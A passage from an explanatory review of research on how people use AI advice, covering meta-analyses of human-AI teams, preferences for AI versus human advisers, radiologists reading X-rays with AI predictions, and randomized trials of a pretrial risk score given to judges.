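
Both compare people who have AI support with people working alone, and with whichever of the person or the AI does better alone.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | mostly not generative | generative only |
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
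| Deciding or creating | loss when deciding, greater gains when creating | AI's lead over people larger when deciding |
| AI better than people alone | larger gain over people, but a loss compared with the AI | larger gain over people |
| Explanations | no significant difference | larger gain over people |
| Dividing the work | no significant difference | better on both comparisons |

AI support clearly helps people on average, and the benefit was nearly the same size for older systems and generative AI. Its exact size is less certain, because small experiments in both meta-analyses tended to report larger benefits, which can happen when researchers publish mainly their successes.

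In both analyses, people with AI support also usually do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. In the newer analysis, only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes allow this comparison, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself.

#### Deciding and creating

In the 2024 meta-analysis, people who chose between fixed options with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). In tasks such as writing text or making images, people working with an AI did better than either alone (*g* = 0.19). That gain was based on only 34 effect sizes and was not significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two types of task was significant.

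Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that people can leave to the AI, while in decision tasks the person and the AI usually both answer the whole question. *AutoAnalysis* points to another possible reason. Generative AI was clearly better than people at decision tasks but about equally good at creative ones, and when an AI is much better than its user, the user has more room to worsen the result. The apparent effect of task type may therefore partly reflect whether the person or the AI performs better alone.

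#### Who is better alone

Whether people or the AI performed better alone was the strongest influence in the 2024 meta-analysis. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). This difference of 1.0 is more than twice the difference between decision tasks and creation tasks. Explanations and confidence figures made no significant difference. Features of the task therefore mattered more than the format of the advice in these experiments, at least for how the combination compared with the better of the two alone.

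Much of this result would occur even if people used advice in the same way everywhere. In the calculation above, people with advice score 0.6 points above the better of people alone and AI alone on book reviews, and 22.8 points below it on hotel reviews, with the same *h* and *f*. If people adopt only part of the advice from a much better AI, their accuracy must be lower than the AI's. A task feature can therefore greatly affect results without changing how people use advice.

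Behaviour probably differs between tasks too. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the tasks differed but the interface, source of participants and AI accuracy (73%) were the same. People's accuracy was 55% alone and 69% with the AI for spotting fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI for classifying birds.

People working alone were wrong about 19% of the birds, so a gain of 9 points means that advice corrected at least 47% of their mistakes. They were wrong about 45% of the hotel reviews, so a gain of 14 points means that it corrected at least 31%. People could probably tell good advice from bad much better when they knew something about the subject, which is how Vaccaro and colleagues explain the result. Some participants also saw a description of how accurate the AI was on that type of case, which may have helped more with birds.

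This experiment is especially helpful because it changed the task while keeping the design the same. The advice improved accuracy in both tasks, but the human-AI combination outperformed the AI alone only for birds. A study of only hotel reviews would not have shown that.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree about explanations

The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between AI support with and without explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (*p* = 0.002). Several differences between the two analyses could explain why their results differ.

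One is the kind of explanation, which before generative AI was often a heatmap or a list of important factors. A language model can write out its reasoning and add information that the person didn't have. In Cohen and colleagues' law experiment, a language model's explanations raised accuracy far more than an expert's explanations did.

Another is generative AI's large advantage over people in decision tasks. The newer result could come from explanations that persuaded people to follow the AI, as the random heatmap probably did for hotel reviews, without helping them spot mistakes.

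The newer meta-analysis can also detect smaller differences because it is larger. But its researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the results as ideas for further experiments. Language models extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

A lack of feedback may explain part of the earlier result. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked whether participants in the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis were told the correct answer after each case. Only ten papers included such feedback. Studies typically had one session and no practice, with a median of 30 cases.

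| Explanations in the 2024 meta-analysis | Effect sizes | Compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

This evidence suggests that explanations help people who can find out when the AI is wrong, and may do harm otherwise. Averaging across both kinds of study would hide this difference. Without explanations, feedback had no clear effect.

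The evidence that feedback makes explanations more useful is thin, though the idea is plausible because people who see the outcomes can learn what an explanation looks like when the AI is wrong. The 24 effect sizes come from few papers, their interval includes zero, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer in all three of their tasks, and explanations still did not improve overall accuracy compared with a confidence figure, so feedback alone is not enough to make explanations useful. *AutoAnalysis* gives no separate result for feedback, so it's unclear whether newer studies found larger benefits because they used feedback more often.

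### When people prefer an AI adviser

Other meta-analyses measure whether people prefer an AI or a human for the same job. This is close to measuring the effect of a label, although many of the studies measured attitudes rather than decisions. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025) proposes that the preference depends on whether people think the AI is more capable than a human and whether the job calls for attention to someone's individual circumstances.

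According to MIT Sloan, a meta-analysis combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Coders rated each situation on whether the AI seemed more capable than a person and whether anyone needed personal treatment. People tended to prefer the AI when it seemed more capable and nobody needed personal treatment, as in forecasting sales or estimating the period of a painting.

The supplement to *AI aversion or appreciation?* divides the situations at the median of each rating. Effects are again in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean that people preferred the AI. The last column is the range that should contain the true effect in 80% of new studies of the same kind.

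| Rated capability of the AI | Need for personal treatment | Average preference (95% interval) | 80% range for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | +0.20 (0.09 to 0.30) | −0.26 to 0.66 |
| Higher | Higher | −0.36 (−0.53 to −0.20) | −0.88 to 0.15 |
| Lower | Higher | −0.40 (−0.59 to −0.22) | −1.15 to 0.35 |
| Lower | Lower | −0.70 (−0.99 to −0.41) | −1.87 to 0.46 |

Changing the source from a human to an AI therefore had opposite average effects in different situations. Vodrahalli and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between art and sarcasm, but the meta-analysis includes their study, so their finding isn't independent support.

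The two ratings predict people's preferences better than the average over all situations does, but the final column shows how much they leave unexplained. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, people would prefer a human in nearly three in ten new studies of the type most favourable to AI. The researchers also asked coders to rate how analytical and how emotional each situation was, but none of the combinations they tried with these ratings significantly predicted people's preferences. Similarly, Conlon and Schwardmann could not predict the effects of a chatbot from broad labels such as "moral" or "complex".

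The ratings of capability will also go out of date. The articles in the meta-analysis go back to 2000 and cover automated aids and robots as well as modern AI, so a preference for a human doctor in a 2006 study is weak evidence about a current language model. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) likewise describe consumers' resistance to AI as changing quickly and often resulting from how researchers study it. They found a small average resistance of 0.21 standard deviations across 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people. Both the subject of the task and a simple feature of the advice, what researchers called the AI, influenced this resistance.

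### Why comparisons between studies don't show causes

A moderator is a feature associated with larger or smaller effects. Although researchers may randomly assign participants within an experiment to receive explanations, they don't randomly choose which experiments include explanations, so the experiments that do may also differ in other ways.

Suppose explanations have no effect, and AI support raises accuracy by 10 points in tasks where the AI is much better than people and by 2 points in other tasks. If 80% of the experiments with explanations use the first kind of task, their average gain is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points. If 30% of the experiments without explanations use it, their average gain is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points. In a meta-analysis, explanations would appear to add 4 points, although the difference comes entirely from the tasks. Adding more experiments chosen in the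 same way would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. If the proportions were reversed, explanations that help could appear to do harm.

The moderators in these meta-analyses overlap in this way. Decision tasks are also tasks where generative AI has a large lead. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants, but researchers may give crowdworkers different tasks from those they give doctors or programmers. The analysis uses a separate regression for each moderator, so it can't identify which one is responsible.

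Adding several moderators to the same regression helps only if researchers have recorded the right ones and the studies contain enough different combinations. Berger, Burton and colleagues added the moderators from the 2024 meta-analysis one at a time, and the association with feedback kept its direction. This makes those moderators less likely to explain the association, but it doesn't rule out other features, such as the quality of the AI's explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that some moderators, such as explanations and the type of AI, interact, but they had too few studies to test this.

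A better method is to take experiments that randomly assign people to different formats of advice in the same task, calculate the effect of format within each experiment, and then compare those effects across tasks. Each estimate would keep the benefit of random assignment, and the spread of the estimates would show how much the effect of format varies from task to task. The two meta-analyses of people working with AI instead report how much the benefit of AI support as a whole varies, so someone choosing between two formats for a new task can't use that spread to decide.

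## Experiments and field trials with doctors and judges

Most participants in the experiments so far were laypeople with little at stake beyond a small bonus. Doctors and judges have years of training, are accountable for the outcomes of their decisions, and often know things about a case that the AI doesn't. Any of these differences could change how they use advice. Researchers have tested this by giving physicians X-rays with different kinds of advice, and by giving courts a risk score in a random half of their cases.

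### X-rays with advice labelled AI or human

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients. Each case came with a chest X-ray, a short description of the patient and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received wrong advice on two randomly chosen cases.

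Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points lower when it was labeled as coming from AI. The other physicians rated it 0.22 points lower, which was not significant. Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the radiologists showed an aversion to AI, but the two effects differ by 0.31 points with a 95% interval of about −0.1 to 0.7, so the groups may not differ at all. The label did not significantly change how often either group's diagnosis was right, and radiologists seem to have followed the AI's advice despite rating it lower.

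Whether the advice was correct mattered far more. The first two rows of the table are calculated from the last two and from the reported differences in accuracy.

| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis with correct advice | 90% | 75% |
| Right diagnosis with wrong advice | 50% | 38% |
| Right on both cases with wrong advice | 28% | 17% |
| Wrong on both cases with wrong advice | 28% | 42% |

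The content of the advice therefore determined about 40% of diagnoses, compared with about 15% of decisions in the résumé experiments, where wrong advice was also random. Advice that names an abnormality probably has more influence because a physician who overlooks the abnormality is unlikely to guess its name, whereas a recruiter who ignored the advice could still choose correctly between two options.

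Radiologists were 12 to 15 points more accurate than other physicians, whether the advice was correct or wrong. But their accuracy depended on the advice about as much as the other physicians' did, falling by a similar amount when the advice was wrong. The physicians worked online with no real patient. They had only about six years of experience on average, and more senior doctors might resist wrong advice better.

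A 2023 follow-up with the same patient cases, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, varied the format of the advice as well as its label. Some physicians saw an annotation marking the relevant area of the X-ray. Annotations improved the accuracy of physicians in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7% and that of radiologists by 3.4%. Only the first gain was statistically significant, which explains the title. But the reported *p*-values imply a 95% interval of about −5 to 9 for the difference between the two gains, so annotations may have helped both groups equally.

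In this study, the AI label made physicians more accurate (odds ratio 2.10, interval 1.22 to 3.59, for advice without annotations) but barely changed their ratings of the advice. This is the reverse of the 2021 result, which came from the same kind of physicians doing nearly the same task. If a label's effect can vary this much between studies of nearly the same task, then a difference between two studies of different tasks is weak evidence that the task caused the difference.

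All the advice in the follow-up was correct, so the study can't show whether annotations also make wrong advice harder to reject, as explanations did in Bansal and colleagues' beer and law tasks.

### Radiologists with AI predictions, clinical history or both

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) measured the value of AI advice separately from the value of a patient's clinical history. They hired professional radiologists through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and showed them X-rays alone, with AI predictions, with the clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's reasons for the scan, which radiologists usually know, as well as vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained on more than 250,000 X-rays but never received clinical histories.

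The AI gave a probability for each possible medical condition. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would treat the patient or follow up. The released data cover 227 radiologists and 324 X-rays, according to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data. Of these radiologists, 159 each read 60 different cases, 15 in each of the four experimental conditions. In another version, radiologists read the same cases in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could see how the AI changed each radiologist's judgement of the same X-ray.

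The clinical history improved radiologists' accuracy on average, but the AI's predictions did not, although the AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists. Radiologists moved their probabilities significantly toward the AI's predictions. This made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. The predictions also helped when the radiologists themselves were uncertain, but reduced their accuracy when they were certain.

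Someone who correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own evidence would do at least as well with the AI as without it. Agarwal and colleagues identify two errors that prevented this. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own evidence, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading even though both came from the same X-ray.

In a simplified example of how these errors combine, half of similar patients have a condition, and a radiologist looking at the X-ray alone puts the probability at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI also says 80%. If the two judgements were independent, the odds would multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if both depend on the same shadow in the image, the AI adds no information, and the right answer is still 80%. A radiologist who assumes independence but gives the AI only half weight multiplies 4 by the square root of 4, which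 gives odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. The AI's prediction has made the estimate worse, even though the radiologist gave it less than full weight.

Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone can't explain this harm, because people who only underweight the AI still move part of the way toward the right answer and so do better with it than without it. In their model, double counting can make people worse off.

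Pooled data from ten datasets show the same underweighting, with people adopting only about a third of the correct advice that contradicted them. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports underweighting in an experiment where the AI gave a qualitative recommendation instead of a precise probability. The tendency to underweight advice may therefore be more consistent across formats and tasks than the effect of advice on accuracy.

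Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes. Radiologists also took longer with the AI's help, which adds to the case for dividing the work. One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, and the physician Eric Topol similarly called for a clear separation of roles in a 2025 editorial, the Radiological Society of North America reported (RSNA, 2025). The proposal depends on how well the AI does alone. Agarwal and colleagues could judge this only against the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test.

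### When the AI also changes the workflow

Hospitals often use AI to decide which scan a doctor reads first, as well as to advise on the diagnosis. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system. Between August 2019 and July 2022, eight sites in the system started using an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue, displays an orange alert and marks the suspicious area. Other scans keep their place and get a grey indicator.

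Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. These raw agreement rates overstate the AI's influence, because radiologists would have reached some of the same conclusions without it.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI detected in the first year after its introduction and 12% in the second. This 18-point fall is about as large as the difference in switching between the heart disease and football tasks, even though the radiologists' task stayed the same. However, the two studies measured reliance differently. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or may have become less critical of it. The AI's interface also improved during the study. A single-session experiment would miss such a change, whatever its cause.

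Individual radiologists also continued to differ. Even after five years, some rejected half of the clots the AI detected and others accepted nearly all of them.

The effect on the workflow is harder to judge. The number of scans rose by 16%, the average time from order to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours, and patient mortality was roughly unchanged. Each radiologist read 10.4 of these scans per month instead of 5.3. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think this suggests the AI made the workflow more efficient. But if these figures cover the same period, the number of radiologists reading such scans in a typical month must have fallen by about 40%, so the hospitals may simply have given the work to fewer people. For scans that showed a clot, the average time rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours, even though the AI moved the scans it flagged to the front of the queue.

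The study was observational, so other changes at the hospitals could explain any of these results. Even a randomized trial of the whole system would not separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the workflow. To do that, a hospital would have to randomize the alert and the scan's position in the queue separately.

### A risk score in a random half of cases

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges soon after an arrest. It uses the defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risks of missing a court date and committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a warning if the risk of violent crime is high. Local rules turn these ratings into a recommendation, such as cash bail or release on a signed promise to return.

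In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe was the first randomized trial of such a score with real judges, in Dane County, Wisconsin. A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases, staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history they were based on. The judge decided the other cases without it. Prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers, so the two groups of defendants should have been alike.

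The early analyses covered 1,891 first arrests. Judges released 74.8% of defendants without cash bail when they had no score and 74.4% when they had one, a difference of −0.4 percentage points (95% interval about −4 to 4). Imai and colleagues concluded that the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a later trial in four Utah counties, with data from 9,855 cases. Utah judges made this decision from paper files, with no hearing and no statements from lawyers or the defendant. The table compares the two trials. Some of the Utah figures are calculated from the published percentages.

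| | Wisconsin, no score | Wisconsin, with score | Utah, no score | Utah, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge more lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

The score had no clear effect on the release rate in Wisconsin but raised it by about 5 percentage points in Utah (interval about 4 to 7). But judges moved toward the recommendation by almost the same amount in both places, 5.6 points in Wisconsin (about 2 to 10) and 6.0 in Utah (4 to 8).

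In Wisconsin, judges imposed cash bail 8 percentage points more often when the score recommended it and 3 points less often when the score recommended release. Release recommendations were more common, so the two changes cancelled out. In Utah, judges were much harsher than the recommendations, so nearly all the changes in their decisions were toward release. Wisconsin's change in how often judges agreed with the recommendations would have predicted the effect in Utah almost exactly, but its change in release rates would have predicted no effect.

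A change of 6 points might not appear everywhere. Judges in Utah disagreed with the recommendations much more often to begin with than judges in Wisconsin, so the score removed about 10% of disagreements in Utah and 19% in Wisconsin. The Wisconsin figure is close to the 23% of disagreements in which laypeople switched in the rearrest experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. But the interval for the Wisconsin figure runs from about 6% to 32%, and the laypeople were predicting crimes, not setting bail.

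The printout also gave judges a convenient summary of the defendant's record, which may have caused part of the effect seen in the trials. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) reports interviews in which judges thought aloud while using the PSA. One said, "I kind of pretty much disregarded the risk scores," and was more interested in the details of the risk factors. Another described deferring to the recommendation when the scores were very high or very low. What people say in interviews is weak evidence of what influences them, but a trial could separate the effect of the score from that of the summary by giving every judge the summary and only half of them the score.

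### Outcomes that nobody observes

To tell whether the score improved decisions, researchers need to know which decisions were right. If a judge releases a defendant, the court can see whether the police arrest that person again. If the judge sets cash bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can see what would have happened after release. A defendant who pays bail may also behave differently than they would have without bail, because the money is at risk. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes they can observe.

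Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a partial solution. They count a decision as wrong if the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, or sets cash bail for someone who would not have committed one after release. Only the first kind of error is visible. But because the trial was random, the share of defendants who would stay out of trouble if released should be the same in both groups. Call this unknown share *T*. Then:

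unnecessary cash bail = *T* − share released who stayed out of trouble

When we subtract one group from the other, *T* cancels out, so we can estimate how much the score changed the rate at which judges set bail unnecessarily, even though we still don't know the rate itself.

In the counts published in 2020, the share of all defendants who were released and had no new arrest was 52.4% without the score and 53.1% with it, so unnecessary cash bail fell by about 0.7 points. Releases followed by a new arrest fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, these two types of error fell by about 2 points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of about 5.5, so the score could have reduced or increased errors.

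Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and a more refined method, and likewise found no significant improvement in accuracy. They also estimated what would have happened if the court had simply followed the score. They could calculate only a range, because following the score would have meant releasing some defendants for whom judges set bail, so *T* doesn't cancel out completely. Even so, the score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' decisions did.

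Such a score could still help judges who knew when to reject it. The Wisconsin judges overruled the recommendation in about a quarter of cases, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no evidence that the score made them better at choosing when to overrule it.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final results from Wisconsin, which agree with the early ones. The score clearly affected some decisions. Among defendants rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, release without cash bail fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of defendants in the group with the score committed a new offence, compared with 27% in the group without it, and the difference was not significant. Missed court dates and days in jail did not change significantly either.

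Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. Defendants with high and low scores behaved more alike than the scores implied, so the advice contained little information. Bail also seemed to prevent few offences, so better advice about it could do little to improve outcomes. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a signed promise but not if they had to pay a small bail.

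Counting bail as correct whenever someone would offend without it ignores the possibility that bail may not have stopped the offence. The Utah analysis therefore distinguishes between defendants whose crimes bail would prevent, those who would offend either way, and those whom bail makes more likely to offend. It then compares decisions under different assumptions about the harm done by bail and by crime. The more harmful cash bail is assumed to be, the more the results favour giving judges the score, because judges given the score imposed bail less often. Two people could therefore accept the same data but disagree about whether the advice helped, because they disagree about how bad it is to jail someone unnecessarily.

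### Comparing doctors with judges

AI advice changed professionals' judgements in both domains, but it did not improve average accuracy in either the X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues or the Wisconsin trial. The causes appear to differ, so this may not be a single finding about professionals in general. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but they combined its predictions poorly with their own. In the Wisconsin trial, the score itself seems to have been less accurate than the judges. Teaching radiologists to combine evidence might therefore help them, but the court would first need a better score.

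The studies don't allow a direct comparison of how much doctors and judges rely on AI. The X-ray experiments used old cases and compared doctors' diagnoses with expert opinion. The bail trials involved real defendants and tracked the judges' decisions and any later arrests. Doctors saw a probability for each condition, while judges saw a set of ratings and a recommendation. Any difference in reliance could come from these differences between the studies rather than from the profession.

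Incentives may also push the two groups in different directions. If a judge releases someone who commits a serious crime, the mistake is visible, but a judge who jails a harmless person will rarely be proved wrong. That gives judges a reason to be harsher than a risk score recommends. The Utah judges were harsher, but when the Wisconsin judges disagreed with the score, they were usually more lenient, so this incentive can't explain how judges behave everywhere.

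Doctors and judges have information that the AI lacks. In Wisconsin, judges had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family. The Wisconsin researchers didn't have all of this information, so they couldn't tell whether a judge who overruled the score had a good reason. In Utah, they obtained the whole file that the judge saw. Agarwal and colleagues randomized the additional information, so only their experiment can measure its value.

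The selective labels problem also occurs in medicine. In the study of lung clots, only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not flag, 54% of the follow-up scans showed no clot according to both the radiologist and the AI. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have worked. A doctor can sometimes order another test to find out, but a court can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

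Labelling the sentiment of reviews has none of these complications. The worker sees the same text as the AI, any careful reader can check the answer, and the label doesn't change what the review says. No profession makes high-stakes decisions under those conditions. An experiment on reviews can show how people respond to a confidence figure or a highlighted word when they and the AI have the same evidence, but not how a radiologist weighs a prediction against a patient's history, or how a judge uses a score when half of the possible mistakes will never be discovered.
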